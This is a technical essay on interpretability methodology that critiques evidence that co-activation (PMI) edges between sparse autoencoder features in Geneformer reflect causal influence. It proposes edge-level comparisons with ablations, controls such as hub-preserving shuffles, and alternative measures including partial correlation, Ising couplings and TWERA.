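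More generally, anything that makes a feature likely to be a target under both methods raises the overlap. How often the feature fires is an obvious candidate. Suppose that half of the features in a layer are common and half are rare, with these chances of becoming a target:

| | Chance of being a PMI target | Chance of being a causal target |
|---|---|---|
| Common features | 98% | 40% |
| Rare features | 81% | 9% |
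| All features | 89.5% | 24.5% |

Suppose also that, within each half, being a PMI target has nothing to do with being a causal target. The expected overlap is then

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.40 + 0.81 \times 0.09}{0.40 + 0.09} \approx 94.9\%$$

This overlap is more than five points above the chance level of 89.5%. With as many targets as in the comparison for layers 0 and 5, its $z$ would be nearly 7, even though frequency would explain all of the excess.

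Frequency can also reduce the overlap. The PMI ceiling keeps very common features out of the PMI set, but these features pass the consistency rule for causal edges more easily because they fire in most cells. If there were many such features, the overlap would fall below chance. The observed $z$-scores therefore don't prove that the two target sets are unrelated, because this effect could be canceling a real association. Comparing features that fire equally often would distinguish these possibilities, but the firing frequencies are unpublished.

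Some targets also seem to respond to almost any ablation. Kendiukhov found features at layer 16 with causal edges from as many as 93 of the 120 sources, whereas the average layer-16 feature, with the probable cap, has at most 1.3 incoming edges. He interprets layer 16 as a place where many different computations converge. He may be right, but these features might also be unusually sensitive to any disturbance, for example because their scores are often close to the TopK cutoff. Either way, a feature that responds to 93 different sources would probably also appear in the causal set of some other group of 30 sources, so its presence there mostly reflects the target rather than any particular source.

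This weakens the argument from disjoint sources, which relies on two separate groups of sources having led to the same targets. If a feature's own properties mostly determine whether it counts as a target, we should expect the same result from almost any two groups.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two methods supports a claim only to the extent that the agreement would have been less likely if the claim were false. In terms of odds,

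$$\frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{agreement})}{P(\text{not claim} \mid \text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(\text{not claim})} \times \frac{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{agreement} \mid \text{not claim})}$$

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 20, the agreement turns even odds into 20 to 1. If it is 1, the odds stay the same no matter how close the agreement is.

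A target overlap of around 90–95% is expected whether or not co-activation edges reflect information flow. If they do, most features in a layer will have at least one such edge, since most features are presumably computed from something. Most features will also have at least one edge if every edge comes from gene identity as a common input. Even edges assigned completely at random would produce this overlap if there were enough of them.

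We can't put exact probabilities on seeing an overlap above 90% if the claim is true and if it is false, but the two are clearly close. If they were 99% and 95%, someone who gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to 51% after seeing the overlap.

A success rate above 90% can carry very little information. In this comparison, chance alone would give an overlap of 90–95%. High percentages usually impress us because we assume that chance would give something like 50% or less. To find the chance rate here, readers need the size of the PMI set as well as the overlap, and Kendiukhov's table lists the two in adjacent columns.

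The target overlap needs the same warning that Kendiukhov gave about module membership in the atlas, for nearly the same reason.

### What the result leaves open

The co-activation edges could all mark real influences even though the overlap is at chance level. If each PMI source affected all of its PMI targets, and the 30 ablated features affected a different and unrelated selection of features, the overlap would still be at chance.

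Kendiukhov's statement that co-activation captures "genuine information flow (not noise)" combines two claims. For features of average frequency, the co-activation counts already make sampling noise a poor explanation, and the overlap adds nothing to that. The overlap also gives no evidence either way on whether the edges reflect information flow or common input.

The comparison doesn't make the causal edges more or less credible. Their support comes from the ablations, subject to the reservations about $d$, the probable cap and the TopK cutoff. For example, a causal edge from a DNA repair feature is no more credible because its target also co-activates with some other feature that nobody ablated.

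Most of the data for a better comparison seem to exist already. Nearly all the ablated layer-0 features have recorded co-activation dependencies, and Kendiukhov measured how each ablation affected every feature at layer 5. If he kept the results for pairs that didn't pass his thresholds, both a PMI and an ablation effect could be calculated for 30 × 4,576, or about 137,000, pairs without new ablations.

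## How to test agreement edge by edge

To test whether co-activation can substitute for ablation, we need to compare the two graphs on the same pairs of source and target features, using the same SAEs and type of cell. Co-activation can fail this test, unlike the target overlap test, because a co-activation graph with the right targets but the wrong sources would score no better than chance.

Kendiukhov's complete map of layer 5 covers the effects of 4,065 layer-5 sources on layer 11, and his atlas has a PMI graph for the same two layers. Layer 11 has 4,598 live features, so a test can compare the map and the graph on about 18.7 million pairs.

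The data for this test seem obtainable. In the data statement for the map, Kendiukhov lists the circuit graphs among the files on GitHub. For the atlas, he lists code, trained SAEs and feature catalogues, but not PMI edges. Anyone could recompute those edges from the public model, the SAEs and about 250 of the public cells. Running Geneformer once on each cell should take minutes. It would be worth checking first that a feature number refers to the same feature in both datasets.

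### A worked example

The map has 443,381 causal edges from layer 5 to layer 11, or 2.4% of all pairs. The number of PMI edges between these layers is unpublished, so suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of pairs have a PMI edge and 40,000 pairs have both kinds of edge.

| | Causal edge | No causal edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI edge | 40,000 | 520,726 | 560,726 |
| No PMI edge | 403,381 | 17,726,763 | 18,130,144 |
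| Total | 443,381 | 18,247,489 | 18,690,870 |

If the two kinds of edge were unrelated, 3% of the causal edges, or about 13,300, would also be PMI edges. Three measures compare the graphs:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{40{,}000}{560{,}726} = 7.1\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{40{,}000}{443{,}381} = 9.0\%, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{7.1\%}{2.4\%} = 3.0$$

Precision is the share of PMI edges that are also causal edges, and recall is the share of causal edges that are also PMI edges. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, the share of all pairs that have a causal edge.

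A lift of 3 would be far too large to be a coincidence. But 93% of the PMI edges would have no matching causal edge, and PMI would miss 91% of the causal edges. Co-activation would then be related to the effects of ablation, but it would not be a usable substitute for ablation.

Reporting the share of pairs on which the two graphs agree would be a mistake, because that share is high whenever most pairs have neither kind of edge. In this example it is 95.1%, and chance alone would give 94.8%.

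A user of the PMI graph would probably pick one source and look up the targets with the highest PMI. The average source has 109 causal edges at layer 11, so we could take each source's top 109 targets and count how many are causal. If the targets were chosen at random, about 2.6 of the 109 would be causal.

Narrowing down the targets this way wouldn't save any ablations, since a single ablation of a source measures its effect on every target. PMI would save compute only if it were accurate enough to replace ablation or could predict which sources are worth ablating. So it's also worth checking whether sources with many PMI edges have many causal edges.

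### Reading the disagreements

PMI would not be wrong in every disagreement. A pair with only a PMI edge might have a common input, but it might also have a real influence that a backup feature hides, or a target active in too few cells to pass the consistency rule. A pair with only a causal edge might involve an effect between different genes, which PMI doesn't count. The source might also suppress the target, so recall should be calculated separately for supporting and suppressing edges.

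Some of the causal edges may be noise, because the map used only 20 cells per source. If only half the edges reappeared in a rerun on other cells, we shouldn't expect PMI to find many more than half.

### Thresholds and rankings

The results of the worked example depend on where we set the PMI threshold. A higher threshold usually gives fewer but more reliable edges, so precision rises and recall falls. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A random ranking gives a flat line at the base rate, which is 2.4% here.

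Relying on a single threshold can be misleading. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) scored pairs of genes by how strongly scGPT's attention connects them and compared the scores with TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and the genes they regulate. The accuracy of the top-ranked pairs fell in all nine runs when the number of cells increased from 200 to 1,000. But AUROC, the probability that a true link scores higher than a false one, rose from 0.86 to 0.93 between 200 and 3,000 cells.

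AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the edges are, so it can be high even when precision is low. In a graph where 2.4% of pairs have an edge, the precision–recall curve is more informative.

The curve may also start badly, because the highest PMI values belong to rare features. The comparison would probably leave out the atlas's strongest links. The map includes only sources that are active at 0.1% of positions or more, and the PMI of a link from such a source can't exceed $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 9.97$. Kendiukhov lists three especially strong links from layer 5 to layer 11, with scores of 10.87, 10.35 and 10.21. The sources of all three are too rare to be in the map, unless they are more common in the data he used to select its features.

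### Strength and sign

To test whether the methods agree on strength, we can rank all the targets of one source by PMI and by $d$, calculate the correlation between the two rankings, and average the correlations over sources. Ranks are convenient because features that are never active together have a PMI of minus infinity, which comes last. Ranking within each source prevents a few sources with large effects and high PMI from producing the whole correlation.

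$d$ should keep its sign. Supporting edges have a negative $d$, so if PMI reflects support, PMI and $d$ should be negatively correlated. Using $|d|$ would count a strongly suppressing edge with a high PMI as agreement.

This test needs $d$ for every pair, including those below the threshold. Kendiukhov writes that he kept the edges that passed, so the other values may no longer exist. Repeating the 17.7-hour run would recover them, and storing one number per pair would take only about 75 MB.

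### An earlier comparison in GPT-2

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared statistical edges with ablations pair by pair. They used GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, and public SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. Over 10 million tokens of text, they calculated four measures of similarity for every pair of features in adjacent layers, more than 6 billion pairs in all:

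- Pearson correlation between the two features' activations.
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens at which both features are active divided by the number at which at least one is.
- Sufficiency, how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- Necessity, how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

PMI wasn't among them, but dividing sufficiency by the later feature's overall frequency and taking the logarithm gives PMI.

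For each measure, they divided the scores into ten bins and drew ten feature pairs per bin from each of the 11 pairs of adjacent layers, or about 1,100 per measure. Then they set the earlier feature to zero, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and recorded the size of the average change in the later feature. The mean effect rose with similarity for all four measures, though most weakly for Jaccard similarity. They conclude that the measures are "at least weak indicators of the true causal effect".

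This is better evidence for co-activation than a target overlap, because each similarity score and its ablation effect belong to the same source and target. But the sampling makes it impossible to calculate recall, because every bin contributes the same number of pairs even though the vast majority of pairs have a similarity near zero. If ablation had an effect in 1% of those near-zero pairs, there would be about 60 million causal edges among them, and a sample of 110 would contain about one.

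The rising effect could also come largely from features that persist between adjacent layers. One feature for the word "panic" has a near-copy in each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from one layer to the next. Ablating such a feature would probably lower its copy even if the model computed nothing new. Balcells and colleagues found that such copies are common, especially in the earlier layers. Repeating the analysis without the copies would show how well similarity predicts the other effects.

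They also found that, between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of feature pairs were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still were in 10 million. They warn that correlations based on so few tokens might be spurious. An edge-level test in Geneformer should therefore set a minimum for the number of positions where two features would be expected to be active together if they were independent, and report how many pairs this excludes.

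### Shuffling that preserves hubs

A lift above 1 doesn't yet show that PMI identifies which source affects which target. If some features are hubs, with many edges in both graphs, the graphs will share edges for that reason alone.

Suppose that a fifth of the sources and a fifth of the targets are hubs, that each of these groups has half the edges in both graphs, and that the edges are otherwise random. Pairs of a hub source and a hub target are then 4% of all pairs but have 25% of the edges in each graph. Counting every combination of hubs and other features, the expected lift is

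$$\left(\frac{0.5^2}{0.2} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.8}\right)^2 \approx 2.44$$

We would then expect about 32,500 shared edges rather than 13,300. The 40,000 in the worked example would be only 1.2 times the number we would expect from hubs alone, without any agreement about particular pairs.

To find the right chance level, we shuffle one graph while preserving each feature's number of edges. We pick two edges at random, say from A to X and from B to Y, and replace them with edges from A to Y and from B to X, skipping any swap that would duplicate an existing edge. After many swaps, the pairing of sources and targets is random. The chance level is the average number of edges that a graph shuffled this way shares with the other graph.

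Hubs can account for much of the apparent accuracy of edge scores. Kendiukhov tested how well correlations between genes in brain tissue recovered the links in TRRUST. The AUROC was 0.76, but a null model that preserved each gene's number of links reached 0.69. Since chance is 0.5, nearly three-quarters of the apparent gain over chance came from how many links each gene had.

### Matching on firing frequency

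Frequency affects both kinds of edge, through the PMI ceiling and the consistency rule. To remove its influence, we can match each causal edge with several pairs that have no causal edge but have similar source and target frequencies. If PMI carries information beyond frequency, it should still be higher for the causal edges than for the matched pairs.

A related test is to predict the causal edges without PMI, then see whether adding PMI improves the predictions. The baseline model would use only each feature's frequency and its number of causal edges. We would fit the model on some sources and targets and test it on different ones, so that it can't just memorise which features are hubs.

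Kendiukhov ran both tests on attention scores from Geneformer, using them to predict which genes respond when another gene is knocked down. The attention scores had an AUROC of 0.704. How much a gene's expression varies from cell to cell was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.881, even though it includes no information about which gene was knocked down. A model with three such simple properties reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered the AUROC by 0.0004.

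He also matched each responding gene with five non-responding genes that had similar expression. The attention scores still had an AUROC of 0.609 among the matched genes, but again did not improve prediction beyond the simple properties. PMI between features might do better, but it should have to pass the same tests.

### Comparing the same gene across cells

Gene identity could be a common input to many pairs of features. We can remove it by changing what PMI uses as the expected number of coincidences. If $n_g$ is the number of positions with gene $g$, and $P(i \mid g)$ is the share of those positions at which feature $i$ is active, the new expected count is

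$$E_{ij} = \sum_g n_g\,P(i \mid g)\,P(j \mid g)$$

The new expected count is how often the features would coincide if they were independent within each gene. Suppose two features are active on the same 14 genes in every cell. Their ordinary PMI is about 7.2. The new expected count equals the observed count, so their score becomes zero.

If the lift disappeared after this change, PMI had been predicting causal edges only by finding features that respond to the same genes. Any remaining lift could still come from cell state.

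The adjusted score needs more data, because 250 cells provide at most 250 observations of each gene. Using all 2,000 cells in the atlas would be better. The score would also miss influences that are the same in every cell, although those carry little information about any particular cell.

### Ablating random directions

Some targets may respond to almost any disturbance. To find them, we can subtract a random direction from the residual stream instead of a feature's direction. Each random ablation should use the same positions and sizes as a real one, so that only the direction differs. An edge should count only if ablating its source changes the target more than nearly all of the random ablations do.

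A hundred random directions would add about 26 minutes to the 17.7-hour run. But Geneformer may be less sensitive to directions it never uses, which would make this control too easy to pass. A stricter control would subtract another feature's direction at the same positions.

In a similar test on attention heads, Kendiukhov ablated the 20 heads whose scores best matched TRRUST. The AUROC for predicting knockdown responses barely changed, from 0.704 to 0.703. Ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, so the heads that looked regulatory mattered less for this prediction than random ones.

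One random control isn't enough. In a smaller version of the experiment, one of three random draws caused a clear drop and the other two didn't.

### A network with random weights

An untrained network can also produce co-activation edges and causal edges. It has the same residual stream, which carries each gene's embedding forward, and it receives the same cells. Researchers could give Geneformer random weights, train new SAEs on its activations and repeat the comparison.

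If the lift were about as high as in the trained network, PMI might really predict the effects of ablations in both networks. But the agreement would then come from the architecture and the input data, so it wouldn't be evidence that PMI had found circuits that Geneformer learned.

### Held-out cells and a second dictionary

If the PMI counts and the ablations use the same cells, an unusual cell can create both a PMI edge and an ablation edge. Since the map used only 20 cells per source, calculating PMI from other cells would be easy. Any PMI threshold should be chosen on one set of sources and tested on another.

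New cells don't remove the effects of the dictionary, such as one concept being split into several features. To address these effects, researchers need to repeat the comparison with a second SAE at each layer and check whether the lift reappears. They can't check whether individual edges reappear, because the features will be different.

Suitable SAEs already exist for layers 5 and 11. In the circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov used a second set trained on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from Tabula Sapiens. With the same K562 cells as input, its features had 18–21% more causal edges at most of the layer pairs he compared, so the choice of SAE affects the graph. Both sets are TopK SAEs trained partly on K562 cells, so they share some bias. Testing an SAE without a fixed number of active features would also show how many edges depend on the TopK cutoff.

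### A smaller test in scGPT

Layers 8 and 11 of scGPT would make a useful second case, because PMI edges may reach only 62.9% of the targets there. Kendiukhov's atlas has roughly 45,000 PMI edges between these layers, which is 1.1% of the possible pairs. Kendiukhov ablated 30 features at layer 8, and each had an average of about 126 causal edges to each later layer. If layer 11 is typical, the 30 features have about 3,800 causal edges to it, of which about 41 would also be PMI edges by chance. An expected overlap of that size is enough to detect a lift of 2, but probably too small to apply all the controls at once.

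## Measures that add conditioning or weights to co-activation

PMI may well do badly in an edge-level test because it depends only on the two features in a pair, not on the other features or the network's weights. Several measures also use either the other features or the weights, without requiring ablations.

### Conditioning on a third feature

Suppose that feature A at layer 0 helps activate feature B at layer 5, which helps activate feature C at layer 11, and that A affects C only through B. Each feature is active at 1% of positions. B is active at half of the positions where A is active, and C is active at half of the positions where B is active. A and C then coincide about 25 times as often as they would if they were independent, so their PMI is 4.66. A PMI graph with a threshold of 3 would connect all three pairs.

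Partial correlation measures how strongly A and C still correlate after we subtract what B predicts about each of them:

$$r_{AC \cdot B} = \frac{r_{AC} - r_{AB}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}}$$

In the chain, $r_{AB}$ and $r_{BC}$ are both 0.495, and $r_{AC}$ is 0.245, which is 0.495², so the numerator is zero and the edge between A and C disappears. To condition on many features at once, we invert the correlation matrix to get $Q$. The partial correlation of features $i$ and $j$ is then $-Q_{ij}/\sqrt{Q_{ii}Q_{jj}}$. Partial correlation removes only linear dependence, so some of the indirect correlation can remain when activations vary in strength.

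The Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, does something similar for features that are either on or off. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fit it to SAE features. They set $s_i$ to 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and model the probability of a whole pattern of activity as

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

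The field $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for the dependence between features $i$ and $j$ that the rest of the model doesn't explain.

Fitting this model directly would require a sum over every possible pattern, of which there are $2^n$ for $n$ features. But the model also gives the log-odds that one feature is active, given all the others:

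$$\ln\frac{P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{others})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{others})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression, so we can fit one feature at a time and halve the coefficients to get the couplings. *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models* (2018) proves that if we limit the total size of the coefficients, this method recovers every coupling as accurately as we like from enough independent samples. Gene positions from the same cell aren't independent, so the proof doesn't cover them.

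### Removing the weakest edge of a triangle

ARACNE, an algorithm that Margolin and colleagues introduced in 2006 to reconstruct gene networks, needs only the mutual information of each pair. It relies on the data-processing inequality. If A affects C only through B, then C can't contain more information about A than B does:

$$I(A;C) \le \min\big(I(A;B),\, I(B;C)\big)$$

ARACNE therefore looks at every set of three connected genes and removes the edge with the least mutual information, unless the difference is within a set tolerance. All three methods give the right answer for the chain:

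| | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 5.64 | 5.64 | 4.66 |
| Correlation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Partial correlation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Ising coupling | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.009 |

ARACNE can also remove a real edge. If A affects C both directly and through B, the direct edge may still be the weakest of the three. Partial correlation and Ising couplings would usually keep it.

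Conditioning can greatly change a whole graph. *Variational Inference for Sparse and Undirected Models* (2016) points out that a sparse set of couplings can produce correlations across an entire Ising system. A correlation or PMI graph may therefore be dense even if few features depend on each other directly.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three groups most cleanly, as did a much simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. The correlation of activations and the similarity of the features' directions both failed. Bhalla and colleagues also tested PMI, but don't list it among the best measures or the failures. The comparison is small, and it shows which measures group related features without testing whether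 they predict the effect of an ablation.

### What conditioning leaves in and takes out

Now suppose B activates both A and C, instead of A activating B. Every number in the table stays the same. Conditioning on B still removes the edge between A and C, which this time was false. But if B isn't in our dictionary, we can't condition on it. The correlation of A and C stays at 0.24, their Ising coupling rises from 0 to 0.95, and ARACNE has no triangle to prune.

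All three methods therefore fail to remove false correlations caused by an unmeasured common input. In Geneformer, a common input could easily be in the part of the residual stream that the SAEs do not capture. It could also be a cell state that no single feature represents well, in which case conditioning would remove only some of the false correlation.

In the original chain, however, conditioning removes the edge from A to C, even though ablating A would lower C's activation. Conditional measures are meant to capture direct dependence, while the ablations in Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing study measure total effects. A comparison between the two would count the missing edge as an error, although both results are correct. To estimate total effects from layer 0 to layer 11, we shouldn't condition on the layers in between.

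We shouldn't condition on later layers either. Suppose A at layer 0 and B at layer 5 are independent, each is active at 1% of positions, and a layer-11 feature is active whenever at least one of them is. At the positions where the layer-11 feature is active, A and B are active together about one-fiftieth as often as expected under independence. Including that feature in the model therefore creates a strong negative edge between two independent features.

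A TopK SAE also complicates conditioning because it fixes the number of active features. Exactly 32 of Geneformer's layer-5 features are active at each position, so the states of all but one determine the state of the last. Conditioning on every other layer-5 feature would therefore leave nothing for layer 0 to explain. For an edge from layer 0 to layer 5, it makes more sense to condition only on the other layer-0 features. But exactly 32 layer-0 features are also active at each position, so we could raise all their coefficients by the same amount, lower the intercept to compensate, and get the same predictions. The coefficients therefore depend partly on the penalty that keeps most of them at zero.

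Negative couplings are also easy to misread as suppression. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often divide a continuous concept among many features, each active over part of its range. If one feature responds to Monday and another to Tuesday, they will rarely be active together and may have a strong negative coupling, even though neither suppresses the other.

### Learning the arrows from activations

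Partial correlations and Ising couplings are symmetric, like PMI. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to learn direction. They averaged the layer-12 activations of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt, trained a TopK SAE with 256 features, and kept the 64 that were active most often. They fitted a linear model that predicts each feature from the others, with a penalty on cycles so that the edges form a directed graph. They got three graphs, each with 226 to 260 edges, using 300 prompts from each of three reasoning benchmarks.

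These arrows are hard to interpret because all the features come from the same layer, so GPT-2 doesn't compute any of them from another. The direction has to come from the fit, which for a single pair depends on scale. Predicting one feature from the other removes the same share of the target's total squared activation in either direction. Apart from the penalties, the pair's squared error is therefore lower when the arrow points to the feature with the larger activations. Multiplying one feature's activations by ten could reverse the arrow.

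To test their graphs, Meherab and colleagues ablated the features with the most outgoing edges and compared the effects with those of ablating random features. The ratio of the two effects averaged 5.65, whereas comparing random features with each other gave about 1. But they ablated the features by setting them to zero in the fitted linear model and didn't rerun GPT-2. The effects therefore come entirely from the fitted edge weights, and the test can't be used to determine whether the edges exist in GPT-2. Many of the random features also had no outgoing edges, so zeroing them changed nothing and the ratio often reached its cap of 10, as they acknowledge.

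### Virtual weights

The network's weights contain information about influence that no activation statistic has. Ameisen and colleagues use them to calculate a virtual weight for each pair of features in their cross-layer transcoders. Each of these features adds a vector to the residual stream at its own layer and at later ones, and has an encoder vector that determines its score from the stream. The virtual weight from source $s$ to target $t$ is

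$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_{s,\ell},\; \mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum is everything the source adds to the stream before the target's layer, per unit of activation. Its inner product with the target's encoder vector is how much that addition raises or lowers the target's score. This calculation requires no data, and the result is the same for every prompt.

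Most virtual weights, however, have nothing to do with how the network behaves. Because of superposition, the features' directions overlap, so almost every pair has a nonzero weight. If the source and target are never active on the same input, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In an 18-layer language model, they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear connection to games.

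One remedy is to restrict the analysis to a narrow task. In one case that kept only the 2,931 features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems, most of the connections made sense.

### Weighting the weights by co-activation

The other remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a co-activation statistic. If $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of source and target, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

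$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the source's average contribution to the target's score, counting only positions where the target is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to positions where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

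$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. Suppose a source is active at 1% of positions, always with an activation of 10, and has four possible targets:

| Target | Virtual weight | Share of target's activity where source is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from the source | 0.30 | 80% | 2.4 |
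| Mostly driven by a common input | 0.02 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Unrelated to the source | 0.80 | 1% | 0.08 |
| Completely suppressed by the source | −0.80 | 0% | 0 |

The unrelated target has one of the two largest virtual weights, but its TWERA is well below that of the target that the network computes from the source.

The other two rows show problems that Ameisen and colleagues report. Many extremely small virtual weights have a high TWERA because their features are active together very often, which means the statistic does more than filter out interference. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because if a source switches a target off completely, the two are never active together and the score is zero.

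TWERA has a simple relationship to PMI. If activations are always 0 or 1, the fraction becomes $P(i \mid j)$, the share of the target's active positions at which the source is also active, and

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = V_{ij}\,P(i)\,2^{\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)}$$

For a given source, ranking targets by TWERA is therefore the same as ranking them by virtual weight times the PMI ratio. A rare target can still get a high score from a handful of coincidences. But the connection itself comes from the network's parameters, and co-activation only determines how much it matters on real inputs. If the virtual weight is zero, there is no edge however often the features co-activate, and a negative weight makes the edge negative.

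TWERA covers only the direct path through the residual stream, not paths through attention or other features. Attribution graphs for single prompts include those paths, and Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' influence scores and the effects of ablating the source features. We can't assume that TWERA would predict ablation effects as well.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) use separate graphs for co-activation and for connections between features. They built the first graph from a biology textbook, linking features that occur in the same passages. The second graph links features in adjacent layers of a language model through a transcoder, and combines the transcoder's weights with the activity of the features along each path.

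For Geneformer, we could calculate a virtual weight from each source feature's direction and each target's encoder vector, using only the published SAEs. But these SAEs decompose the residual stream itself, not what each layer adds to it, so the weight would measure how strongly the source's direction activates the target if it passes through the layers in between unchanged. With these weights, we would therefore mostly find content that persists across layers, and miss targets that the layers in between compute from the source. Finding those targets would require training transcoders on Geneformer's feed-forward layers.

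### Downstream targets as a guide to behaviour

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary test of whether a feature's TWERA-ranked targets help predict what the feature does. It begins with two features that are active on the word "green" and promote green-related words. When a language model answers a question about the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

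The feature that changes the answer connects downstream to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other feature connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that web pages use for colours. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the prompt asks for the hex value of green. Inhibiting it on such a prompt changed the model's answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

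The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have this effect, and scored the correct feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
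|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream targets | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream targets helped more than the promoted words did, but the improvement from 0.457 to 0.381 is only about a quarter of a place in a group of four. With ten groups and no margin of error, it could easily be luck. No condition ranked targets by virtual weight alone or by co-activation alone, so we also can't tell whether the improvement came from combining them. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

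### What activations can't determine

A more general question is whether any statistic based on activations could predict the effect of an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study the usual way of finding important features, scoring each one by how its activation varies with the model's output. Researchers then ablate the top-scoring features, or steer with them by adding their directions to the residual stream.

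Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, such scores do not determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect. Suppose the activations in a dataset never vary in some direction. Two networks could give identical outputs on all the data but respond in opposite ways when we shift the activations in that direction. Every statistic based on the data would be the same for both networks.

Activations from n inputs can differ in at most n − 1 directions, which is a severe limit for small samples. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so the activations in each group could differ in at most 10 directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger sample helps, but the 2,000 cells in the atlas can still differ in at most 1,999 directions, while Geneformer represents each cell with about 2.3 million numbers (about 2,000 positions with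 1,152 dimensions each).

We can avoid this problem by calculating gradients, since they come from the network itself. A gradient gives the first-order effect of an intervention, which is what the effect would be if the output kept changing at its initial rate. The main theorem compares this effect with the prediction from a linear regression of the output on the feature. The difference between them is exactly the sum of three terms.

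One term comes from curvature. If the output is $x^3$ and the data contain only $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the regression line has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. Another term comes from variables that change with the feature in the data but stay fixed during the intervention. If two features are always equal and the output equals the second, a regression on the first predicts an effect of 1, but intervening on the first has no effect. The same happens with the unused part of a split concept. The last term is a covariance that matters for ablations but not for steering by a fixed amount.

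In tests on four language models, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 3–5% of the regression coefficient. When ablating a single feature had any effect, gradients predicted the right sign in 91–97% of cases and regression in 17–35%. Regression scored so low partly because it used only the last token position, so it predicted no effect for features that were never active there, which counted as wrong. For every combination of model and task, ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation.

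### The mean and covariance parts of an ablation

The covariance term shows where co-activation comes in. Let $z$ be a feature's activation at some position, and $\Gamma$ the amount by which the output would change per unit added in the feature's direction. An ablation removes $z$, so its average first-order effect is

$$-\mathbb{E}[z\,\Gamma] = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]}_{\text{mean term}} \;\underbrace{-\,\operatorname{cov}(z,\Gamma)}_{\text{covariance term}}$$

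The mean term is what we would get by multiplying the feature's average activation by the network's average sensitivity to it. The covariance term corrects for the network being more sensitive at some positions than at others. Guo and colleagues show that the ratio of their sizes is

$$\frac{|\text{covariance term}|}{|\text{mean term}|} = |\operatorname{corr}(z,\Gamma)| \times \frac{\operatorname{sd}(z)}{|\mathbb{E}[z]|} \times \frac{\operatorname{sd}(\Gamma)}{|\mathbb{E}[\Gamma]|}$$

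Rare features have a large standard deviation relative to their mean. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, this relative spread is 1 if the feature is active at half the positions, and about 12 if it is active at one position in 144, like the average Geneformer feature. Suppose the output is sensitive to the feature only where the feature is active. The relative spread of $\Gamma$ is then also about 12, its correlation with the feature is 1, and the covariance term is 143 times as large as the mean term. Multiplying the averages would miss more than 99% of the effect. In the experiments, the covariance term was larger than the mean term for a substantial share of the features.

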